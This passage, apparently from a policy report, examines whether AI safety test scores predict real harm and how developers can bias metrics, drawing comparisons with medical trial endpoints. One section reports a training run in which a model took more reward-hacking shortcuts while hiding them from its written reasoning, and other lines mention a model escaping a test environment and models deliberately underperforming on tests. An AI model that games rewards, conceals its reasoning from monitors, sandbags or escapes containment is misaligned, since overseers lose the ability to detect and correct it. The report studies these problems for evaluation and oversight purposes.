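OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders cannot tell whether it met the same threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed unless they see that threshold and both models' results.

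## Do scores on AI safety tests predict real harm?

Even if every developer published its thresholds and results, outsiders would still need to know whether a better score means less harm. Drug researchers check whether treatments that improve a biological marker also help patients, but few AI safety tests have had a similar check. Safety tests can give good evidence about how often a model misbehaves on test prompts, at least when the misbehavior is fairly common. Much less evidence connects those results to real harm.

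### From a refusal to an injury

Many safety tests measure the refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests that a model declines to answer. This rate may not predict injuries, because several steps separate the two and the connection can fail at any of them.

| Step | Why the refusal rate may mislead |
|---|---|
| Testers send dangerous prompts | The prompts may leave out some dangers |
| Real users send their own | They may rephrase a request, split it over several messages or keep trying |
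| The model answers some of them | The answer may be wrong, or add nothing to what a textbook contains |
| Someone uses the answer | Most people who ask may never act on it |
| The use causes an injury | One use may hurt nobody, and another may hurt thousands |

Halving the share of dangerous requests that a model answers may reduce harm by less than half, because people can try again after a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous prompts, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one answer ($1 - 0.99^{500}$). If the developer halves the failure rate by raising refusals to 99.5%, the chance is still 92%.

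Real harm also depends on how often users make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying the share of test prompts of each kind that a model answers by how common that kind of request is in real use. The table shows this calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

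| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answers per million real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

This adjustment can reverse a ranking. Claude 3 Opus refused 84% of prompts across the benchmark, and a small version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 71%. But Llama refused more of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common of the four kinds. Across all four, Llama would answer about 13,700 of every million real requests and Opus about 20,000. Opus still did better on the other three kinds, so which model is safer depends on how much worse a bad answer about self-harm is than an explicit story. The calculation assumes that models refuse real requests as often as test prompts of the same kind.

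Two models with the same failure rate can also do very different amounts of harm if one has more users. The same paper tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These are estimates of exposure, not counts of teenagers who came to harm.

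For some harms, researchers can roughly estimate every step from test score to real harm. The paper's example is copyright infringement by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a medium-sized platform with 3.6 million requests a year. The model failed on 0.6% of copyright prompts. About 1% of real requests try to get around a model's safeguards, around 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, and a typical award is about \$31,600. Multiplying these gives an expected cost of roughly \$10,000 a year. The estimate is crude, partly because it treats every such attempt as a copyright request. But courts and companies at least keep records of lawsuits and damages, whereas most of the equivalent figures for an engineered pathogen would be guesses.

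### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

These calculations appear in a review of how researchers build safety benchmarks. The reviewers searched a library of preprints and papers from major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for titles or abstracts containing "benchmark" and terms such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". They then read the abstracts to confirm that each paper introduced a safety benchmark. They analyzed the benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, after about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure.

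This is a reasonable way to find common problems, but the sample isn't random, and the reviewers describe their counts as indicative. A search of published papers also misses tests that companies and governments keep private, such as the NSA's classified benchmark.

The first limitation they found is narrow coverage. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks, usually with prompts written in advance. Another 33 look for new forms of risks that researchers already expect, and only two are designed to discover entirely unforeseen behavior. A model can therefore do well on most of these benchmarks and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test.

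The second concerns how benchmarks express risk. For 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts. One gives 10 rude answers, and the other gives working instructions for a bomb once. The second model's failure rate is one-tenth as high, even though its one failure is much worse. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

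Pass-or-fail results can work when every failure is a serious harm. They worked in CAST, which recorded whether each patient survived or died. A benchmark's failures, however, may range from writing an insult to helping someone build a weapon.

The third limitation is that each benchmark score is two steps removed from what it is meant to measure. Researchers turn a broad idea such as "safety" into a set of prompts, then turn the model's answers into a number. About two-thirds of the benchmarks (143) test only single exchanges, though real conversations can become harmful gradually. Few benchmarks connect their scores to outcomes outside the test. MEDFAIR does, by linking measures of fairness in medical AI to established measures of clinical performance.

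### How much can a clean result prove?

Before asking whether a model's answers cause injuries, a regulator needs to know how often the model gives harmful answers at all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how much a test can reveal about this. Suppose a model is either risky, giving a harmful answer to a share $p$ of test prompts, or safer, doing so half as often. If a test with 520 independent prompts produces no harmful answers, the odds that the model is the risky one change by a factor of:

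$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{520}$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, so a regulator who started with even odds would still think there was a 44% chance that the model was risky. One harmful answer would multiply the odds by 1.54, raising the chance to 61%. The next table shows how the results change with the harm rate, again starting from even odds.

| Harm rate if risky | Harm rate if safer | Chance of "risky" after no harmful answers | Chance of "risky" after one harmful answer |
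|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

The paper measures evidence by the logarithm of the change in odds. If a risky model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, one harmful answer is 1.7 times as informative as a test with none. If the rate is 1%, a test with no harmful answers is 1.4 times as informative as one harmful answer. At that higher rate, a single failure counts in the model's favor, because a risky model would usually fail about five times in 520 prompts.

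The paper therefore concludes that safety tests have some value. If a risky model would fail on 1% of prompts, 138 prompts without a failure are enough to halve the odds that the model is risky, and 458 are enough to cut them tenfold. Rarer failures are much harder to rule out. If a risky model would fail fewer than about 14 times in a million prompts, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds. The sensible response is to decide in advance what a test could establish and look for other evidence about the rest.

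Besides adding prompts, testers can improve a test by using expert attacks. Suppose an expert attack would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a risky rate of 0.1%. But an attack that breaks 90% of both unsafe and safe models provides no evidence about whether a model is safe. To judge how useful an attack is as a test, a regulator therefore needs to know its success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones.

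Testers can show that a model is capable of giving a harmful answer by reproducing one, but they cannot rule out that capability with any number of clean results.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but hundreds of similar prompts may reveal little more than a few dozen varied ones. The results also cover only behavior in the test. Real users may ask different things, and a model may behave better if it recognizes the test. Even a perfect estimate of how often a model gives harmful answers would not show how often people use those answers to hurt someone.

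### Do changes in a score predict changes in outcomes?

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) takes medicine's method of comparing surrogates with outcomes across trials and applies it to software. Each product change counts as a trial, an offline test score is the surrogate, and user behavior is the outcome. If changes that raise the score also reliably improve the outcome, a company can release new versions based on the score alone. Otherwise it needs an A/B test with real users.

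Companies usually check things like whether a test agrees with human judges about individual answers, rather than whether its scores predict real harm. A test can agree with the judges even if improving the score doesn't help users. Similarly, a complete response (no detectable cancer after treatment) predicts how long a breast cancer patient will live, but a drug's effect on the rate of complete responses hardly predicts whether it will help patients live longer.

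Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, tried the method on headlines from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. Excluding experiments with faulty randomization or too few views left 183 pairs of headlines. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each headline five times from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get. Schultzberg then checked whether the difference in ratings within each pair predicted the difference in clicks.

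Random error in the ratings and clicks makes any relationship look weaker than it is, so Schultzberg estimated this error and removed it. The corrected $R^2$ was still only 0.023, about as low as the figure for complete response in breast cancer. For Schultzberg to be 90% confident that a new headline would get more clicks than the old one, it would have had to score 134 points higher. The scale has only 100 points, so every headline still needed a live test.

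This result is not surprising, because a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. A test designed to predict clicks might have done much better. Schultzberg acknowledges the mismatch and presents the case as an illustration. The case shows that a precise score can be useless for predicting a particular outcome, but it is not evidence that safety scores fail to predict harm.

Many safety tests use one AI model to judge another's answers, and Schultzberg also shows how a small bias in the judge can reverse a result. In one example, a new version of a system gives good answers 2 percentage points more often than the old one. But the judge recognizes only 87% of the new version's good answers, compared with 90% of the old version's, so the new version appears to be 0.25 points worse. Running more prompts would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

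Combining different kinds of changes can also create a false relationship between the score and the outcome. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which the score has no relationship to the outcome, but pooling them gives an $R^2$ of 0.81. Something similar could happen when comparing simple chatbots with AI agents. The agents might have worse safety scores and also do more harm, because they can act on their own. Even so, an agent with a better score would not necessarily be safer than another agent.

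Schultzberg's method would work best for common harms, such as bad advice or abusive replies, which a company could count in an A/B test. Rare harms would require impractically large tests. If a change to a model halved the rate of a harm that affects one user in a million, an A/B test would need about 47 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Researchers would need dozens of such tests to validate a score. No such trial is possible for a harm like an engineered pandemic.

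### A penalty that hid a model's shortcuts

AI models sometimes get good marks in training by taking a shortcut, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Developers call this reward hacking. One way to catch it is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because that text often refers to the shortcut.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released.

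During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who tracked only the first measure would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

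The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so much of the 61% fall may have happened because it wrote less about each one. When Google removed "thought visibility" in a comparable run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google took this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the fall.

The penalty suppressed talk of shortcuts while signs of actual shortcuts rose, much as encainide and flecainide in CAST suppressed premature heartbeats while deaths rose. Researchers found both problems because they also measured something closer to the harm.

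But the drugs killed patients, whereas the penalty may not have caused any extra shortcuts, because models can get better at finding shortcuts as training continues even without a penalty. The penalty's clearest effect was to make the reasoning less useful for detecting shortcuts. With the drugs, a heart monitor could still count a patient's premature beats correctly. In this respect, the penalty was more like the holes in a cigarette filter, which made the readings from smoking machines misleading.

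The comparison with CAST is also limited because CAST counted deaths, while Google counted shortcuts in training, which hurt nobody. A released model could cause harm by taking a hidden shortcut while managing a hospital's records, for example, but this experiment did not measure how often that happens. It was also a single small run, so larger models or other penalties might produce a different result.

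Some models may be better at hiding things than others. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

### Why incident records don't settle the question

None of the studies above compares models' safety scores with the harm those models cause after release, which would be the most direct check. At most, they estimate harm by combining test results with assumptions about how people use the models.

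A single case cannot establish that test scores predict harm, even if it looks like a successful prediction. The Chinese model Kimi K3, for example, escaped from a testing environment the month after government testers found that its cyber safeguards had failed. That case does not show how many models with similar results caused no harm, or how many with better results caused harm. The test and the escape also involved different behavior.

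When a harm is rare, researchers have few cases to check test scores against. If 20 models have different scores on a pathogen test and none has contributed to an outbreak, researchers cannot tell whether the scores predict outbreaks. If one model later does contribute, they will have a single case, and they may not be able to tell how much the model contributed, because the attacker might also have used textbooks, search engines and other models.

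Records of more common harms are also hard to interpret. Suppose one company's model causes 20 incidents, and the company detects and reports 16. Another company's model causes 80, but the company looks less carefully and reports only eight. The more dangerous model would appear twice as safe. Outsiders also need to know how many people use each model and for what, and companies hold most of that information. Governments sometimes learn of serious incidents only when a company chooses to announce them, as the EU did with the Hugging Face break-in.

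Using a score to decide which models to release makes it harder to find out whether the score predicts harm. If a company withholds every model that fails a test, nobody learns whether those models would have caused harm. If it adds safeguards to the models with worse scores, those models may cause fewer incidents than the others, even if the test correctly measured their original danger. Schultzberg describes a similar problem in ordinary software, where the relationship between score and outcome can weaken unnoticed once a company stops running A/B tests on versions with high scores. Schultzberg's remedy is to keep running live tests on a random sample of those versions. That may be acceptable for a customer-service chatbot, but no regulator would allow the release of a random sample of models that failed a pathogen test.

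For rare and severe harms, researchers can still test some of the steps between a safety score and the harm. For example, they could randomly assign novices to work with different models and measure how many complete a difficult but harmless laboratory task. If models with worse safety scores helped more novices succeed, that would be evidence that the score tracks practical help. The experiment would not measure how many people want to build a weapon, or how often other obstacles would stop them.

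## How could developers' participation move AI criteria away from harm, and what does it add?

Researchers have checked few AI safety scores against real harm, so a regulator who takes a developer's advice about a metric may not learn for years whether the advice was good. The developer may not know either, and its staff could sincerely recommend a metric that makes their models look safer than they are.

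A regulator that excluded developers would make mistakes too, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. Developers have also found serious faults in tests that outsiders wrote.

### How an honest developer could shift each decision

A developer could influence any of the five decisions that make up a metric. In the table, "documented" means that a company has made this kind of choice, whether or not it meant to weaken the test.

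| Decision | What the developer might favor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | Harms it can already measure | Hypothetical |
| Which measure stands for it | Tests its products already pass | Documented only in other industries |
| How testers run the test | A weak effort to draw out the model's abilities | Documented only in other industries |
| Where the threshold lies | A level that its next product will not cross | Documented only in other industries |
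| Who reads the result | A narrow reading of a bad result | Documented for AI |

A developer with a good test for cyberattacks and none for manipulation may sincerely advise a regulator to start with cyberattacks. Companies have chosen short lists of harms for their own frameworks. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focused on malicious use and loss of control, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework the same year. But OpenAI gave reasons other than a lack of good tests, and xAI mainly cited the difficulty of anticipating every use of a model. Outside pressure can lengthen such a list. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation, following the EU's Code of Practice.

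Developers are most familiar with the tests they use in their own work, and may recommend one because it has worked well for them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* sets out a theoretical model in which companies gain by steering a benchmark toward their strengths, and gain more as more depends on the score. They can do this by influencing which questions are included, without changing the scoring. The clearest real case is still tobacco, where Philip Morris promoted a common test method that brought the European Marlboro's tar reading just under the legal limit.

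xAI's use of the lying benchmark MASK raises a similar question. xAI used it to judge whether the risk of losing control of a model was acceptable. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals of its own with disastrous results. That is probably too strong, since a model that lies is harder to control. But a model could pass MASK and be dangerous in many other ways. None of this shows that xAI picked MASK because its models did well on it.

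**Procedures.** The software that testers put around a model can affect its score as much as the model does. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a benchmark's organizers report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with their software and 78% with Anthropic's. On a test of dangerous abilities, the lower score would suit the developer. Its staff could get it without cheating if they stopped looking for improvements to the software once the model had scored low enough to pass. Outsiders can rarely see how hard a developer tried, so the clearest cases come from other industries, such as carmakers' use of the leeway in Europe's laboratory fuel test.

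AI developers could push regulators for looser thresholds, as European carmakers did when they lobbied over the road limit on nitrogen oxides. Nobody has documented an AI developer setting a threshold just above the level its next model would reach, but developers have loosened their commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. The developers also added 173 new commitments, and when these are counted as changes, the 230 make up slightly under half of the total.

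Developers often removed numbers when they revised their thresholds. Google DeepMind once said, as an example, that research moving at twice its 2020–2024 rate would cross one of its thresholds. A later version referred only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without the number, DeepMind has more room to decide that a model has not crossed the threshold.

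Developers' published accounts of their changes failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu does not infer intent, since the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe what is new. Language models did much of the classification, and only Zhu checked it by hand.

When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the model's MASK results did not pose serious concerns because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI's rule, which required a lying rate below half, made no exception for a model's purpose. xAI may have been right about the risk, but a developer that knows its product well can usually think of a reason why a bad result matters less than it seems. OpenAI also interpreted its own ambiguous rule narrowly when it released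 GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Choosing the best of ten metrics

Even if every candidate metric is accurate on average, a developer can gain a lot by choosing among them. Suppose a developer and a regulator are considering ten metrics for the same model. Each gives a score $X_i$ equal to the model's true safety $S$ plus an error:

$$X_i = S + e_i, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, 10$$

The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the regulator picked a metric at random, the score would be right on average. But suppose the developer recommends the metric on which its model scores best, and the regulator agrees. The score is then $S$ plus the largest of the ten errors, which on average is:

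$$E[\max(e_1, \ldots, e_{10})] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 10\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single error is below $x$. The adopted score overstates the model's safety by about 1.54 standard deviations, even though all the data are genuine.

This can easily change a test's outcome. A model whose true safety is one standard deviation below the threshold would pass a randomly chosen metric 16% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the ten 82% of the time ($1 - 0.841^{10}$).

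Real metrics are not independent, because they often use similar prompts and miss similar things. Suppose each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$. Each error then has a part $c$ that all ten metrics share and a part $u_i$ of its own:

$$e_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_i$$

The shared part is the same whichever metric the developer picks, so the choice affects only the separate part. The average overstatement therefore shrinks to $1.54\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

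| Correlation between errors | Average overstatement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 |

Correlated metrics are not safer, though, because if their shared error hides a danger, all ten will miss it no matter who chooses among them.

How long the overstatement lasts depends on where the errors come from. If the model did well on the chosen metric by luck, the developer's next model will probably lose the advantage, but later models will probably keep it if it came from how the company trains them.

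### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of this effect in AI comes from a leaderboard where companies chose among models rather than metrics. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

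The best-scoring version of a model may owe its score to real quality as well as luck. To measure the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance, but a company could still have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

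Frequent testing also gave companies more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of it and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark that closely tracks the site's rankings. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, their win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved much less, so the models had mainly become better at this kind of test.

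Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their employer's position gives them a reason to criticize the leaderboard, but it is also how they discovered the private testing. The study did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so it cannot show how much Meta gained. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later described something that goes beyond an honest choice among results. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that he said the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

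A regulator's test could give developers a reason to want low scores instead of high ones. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, expect benchmarks to help determine which models the EU treats as posing systemic risk. A company might then prefer the version of its model that scores lowest. They also cite research showing that developers can deliberately make a model underperform on a test.

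### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems by Epoch AI, a research organization. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI can see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and did not yet have it when the benchmark was announced in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems, according to Epoch AI's statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

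In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems, while no other model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI tested the public version the following April and found that it solved about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* attributes the higher figure to a version with more computing power, so the gap does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

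Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation. This seems too harsh, because Epoch AI kept the right to test any model and publish the results, and it published a score far below the one its sponsor, OpenAI, had announced. But OpenAI had access to most of the solutions, which its rivals did not, and outsiders did not know about that access when it announced its result.

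### Who pays the evaluators?

Funding is a more general problem for safety tests. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen only when a developer agrees to them or pays for them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. There are already disagreements over what these evaluators may publish.

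Developers have a legitimate reason to check an evaluator's report before publication, because it could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that strict review rules could delay disclosures or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. The hope of another contract could do the same. AEF-1, a new standard for evaluators, requires them to disclose financial dependence, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but disclosure does not remove that dependence.

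*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when developers fund their evaluator. Six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 simulated months. To study capture, the researchers made the evaluator a company that sells developers up to 10 attempts at a test, with only the best score kept, and early information about what new tests reward. Some developers also have extra money to spend on these advantages, and scores come out without delay, which makes the effect as large as possible.

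The researchers ran this 30 times with developers that followed simple rules, and twice with a language model making the decisions. In the two language-model runs, the gap between benchmark scores and customers' satisfaction grew by 0.011 and 0.008. For comparison, most of the developers' abilities started between 0.25 and 0.55. The share of spending that went to safety fell slightly. The effect on competition was inconsistent, because the largest companies gained ground in the rule-based runs but lost it in the language-model runs.

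This is weak evidence because two runs cannot establish the size of an effect, and letting developers keep their best score almost guarantees that scores will rise faster than quality. Satisfaction is also not the same as safety. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and have not yet modeled a developer that sponsors a benchmark, as OpenAI sponsored FrontierMath.

### What developers add

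The strongest reason to involve developers is that they know things about their models that outsiders don't. For example, an outside tester might have been reassured by the reasoning of Google's accidentally penalized model, because only Google's staff knew about the penalty. Developers can also provide versions of a model without safeguards, and they see failures among users that no test has anticipated.

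Developers are also well placed to notice when a test is wrong. CORE-Bench, which a Princeton team runs, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the organizers that they were using unsuitable software and marking some correct answers as wrong. Some tasks allowed no rounding differences, and others were so vague that a valid interpretation counted as a failure. The organizers spent three days checking these claims. They changed the grades on eight tasks and removed a ninth, which was impossible because its data were no longer online. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95%.

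The organizers had tested their benchmark carefully, but the best score was about 20% when they built it. Many of its faults appeared only when a model was good enough to solve a task in a way the organizers had not expected. Developers have the most capable models first, so they will often be the first to see such faults.

OpenAI found a larger problem in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct programs and others accept incomplete ones. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark to other developers, and it withdrew the recommendation. Tests written by experts need this kind of checking too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the company corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, after an AI-assisted review flagged fatal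 errors in about a third of them.

Speed matters because an AI benchmark can go out of date within months. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. The FTC, by contrast, took 42 years to withdraw its guidance on the cigarette test.

Carlini's corrections were right, but they raised the score of his employer's model. A developer has less reason to look for errors that make its model look better. Suppose a test of 100 dangerous tasks wrongly records 10 of a model's failures as successes and 10 of its successes as failures. The errors cancel out, so the total is correct. If the developer reports only the first 10, the corrected test will understate the model's abilities by 10 tasks, even though every correction was accurate. A regulator that accepts corrections from developers therefore also needs someone to look for errors that favor the developers.

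### Can developers inform without choosing?

One compromise is to let developers supply information but give them no say over the measure or the threshold. As far as outsiders can tell, the US government's classified benchmark follows this rule. The rule would avoid the bias in the ten-metric example, which comes entirely from letting the developer choose.

However, a developer also makes a choice when it decides which metrics to tell the regulator about. Suppose it mentions only the three on which its model scores best, and the regulator picks one of them at random. The score still overstates safety by about 1.07 standard deviations on average, so taking away the developer's final say removes less than a third of the bias. An honest developer could cause this by recommending the metrics that seem most sensible to it. The regulator would do better if it knew about all ten, but it may have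 no way to learn of them except from the developer.

Developers can also limit which measures are possible by controlling access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can test their models and how. Many rigorous audits need more than the ability to send prompts and read the answers, so a developer that offers only this rules out those audits, even if it never discusses metrics.

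A company's product design can also force a choice on testers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead, so testers had to decide whether to count those answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when those answers counted, and dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Either choice is defensible, depending on whether the test is meant to measure the model or the product customers use.

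Developers' help is probably hardest to separate from influence over the test when the goal is to draw out a model's abilities. The CORE-Bench organizers suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better with Anthropic's software because Anthropic had tuned the two to work together. Without such software, a regulator may underestimate what the model can do, but using it means the developer has supplied part of the test procedure. Corrections are easier to manage, because the organizers could check each of Carlini's claims and decide for themselves.

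The case for excluding developers is strongest for thresholds. To set one, a regulator has to decide how much risk the public should bear, and building a model gives a company no special authority on that question. Developers would still have some influence, since regulators need to know what current models can do and what safeguards cost. But a regulator can consider this information and still set a threshold that the next model will fail. It has much less freedom in choosing measures while it depends on developers for access to models and the tools to test them.

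## What does independent endpoint review achieve in medicine?

Drug regulators depend on companies too, because sponsors run most of the trials of their own products. One safeguard is independent endpoint review, in which experts with no stake in the result decide whether each reported heart attack or stroke was one, without knowing which treatment the patient received. This protects a trial against biased counting, which matters most when the patients' doctors know who is taking the drug, but it does not help if the trial measures the wrong outcome.

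### Three bodies with different jobs

People often confuse the committee that does this checking with two other groups of outside experts.

| Body | What it decides | What it sees | Who usually appoints and pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudication committee | Whether each reported event meets the trial's definition | One patient's records at a time, without the treatment | The sponsor, often through a research organization |
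| Data monitoring board | Whether to recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial | Interim results for each treatment group | The sponsor, or the public funder |
| FDA advisory committee | Whether the evidence, including the choice of endpoint, supports approval | The company's results and the FDA's analysis | The FDA |

The sponsor therefore often pays the people who check its trial. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) describes a monitoring board as an independent body that the sponsor convenes. To limit the conflict of interest, the FDA's draft guidance says board members should have no financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors beyond payment for their work on the board, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The FDA's 2006 guidance said only that they should "generally"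 have none.

The FDA also wants sponsors to keep adjudication separate from monitoring. Clinical Leader (2024) explains that a monitoring board may know which group is doing better, and this could influence how its members classify a doubtful case.

### How a committee classifies a heart attack

Suppose a patient in a drug trial goes to the hospital with chest pain, and a blood test finds raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The doctor at the trial site suspects a heart attack and reports it. Trial staff collect the blood results, the heart tracing and the discharge letter, then black out anything that reveals which treatment the patient received.

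Two cardiologists separately read the patient's file and compare it with a written definition of a heart attack. The definition might require troponin above a set level, plus either chest pain or a change in the heart tracing. A high troponin reading is not enough by itself, because other conditions, such as kidney disease, can raise it.

If the cardiologists disagree, the next step depends on the trial. *Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’* describes a trial of stopping statins in older people, in which one reviewer explains the decision to the other. If they still disagree, a third reviewer reads the file without seeing their answers and makes the final decision. Other trials send the case to a larger group, which tries to reach a consensus.

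Cancer trials use a similar process for scans. Hospitals send them to a central office, where radiologists who do not know which treatment each patient received measure the tumors. Under the usual rules, a cancer counts as having progressed if the combined diameter of the measured tumors has grown by at least 20% from its smallest recorded value, or if a new tumor has appeared. Often two radiologists read each set of scans and a third settles disagreements.

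Many trials do without independent review. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* covers 237 cancer trials whose main endpoint was progression-free survival. In 105 of them, neither patients nor doctors knew who received which treatment, and 111 used blinded central review. Thirty-nine did both, so 60 (25%) did neither.

### How often does central review change the result?

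On average, independent endpoint review barely changes the estimated treatment effect. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* cites a 2016 review of 47 trials in which Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, compared treatment effects based on the investigators' judgments with those based on independent reviewers' judgments. Cochrane divided one effect by the other, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The average ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.04.

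Committees can overrule many individual reports without changing a trial's result. In ADVANCE, a trial in 11,140 people with diabetes, site doctors reported main outcome events in 2,443 participants. The committee confirmed them in 2,077 and found events in 48 more, according to *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process*. The estimated reduction in risk from lowering blood pressure was 8% before adjudication and 9% after. In SHARP, a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in kidney patients, the committee rejected a quarter of the reported heart attacks and similar events. *Impact of Outcome Adjudication in Kidney Disease Trials* found that the estimated reduction was 20% before adjudication and 17% after.

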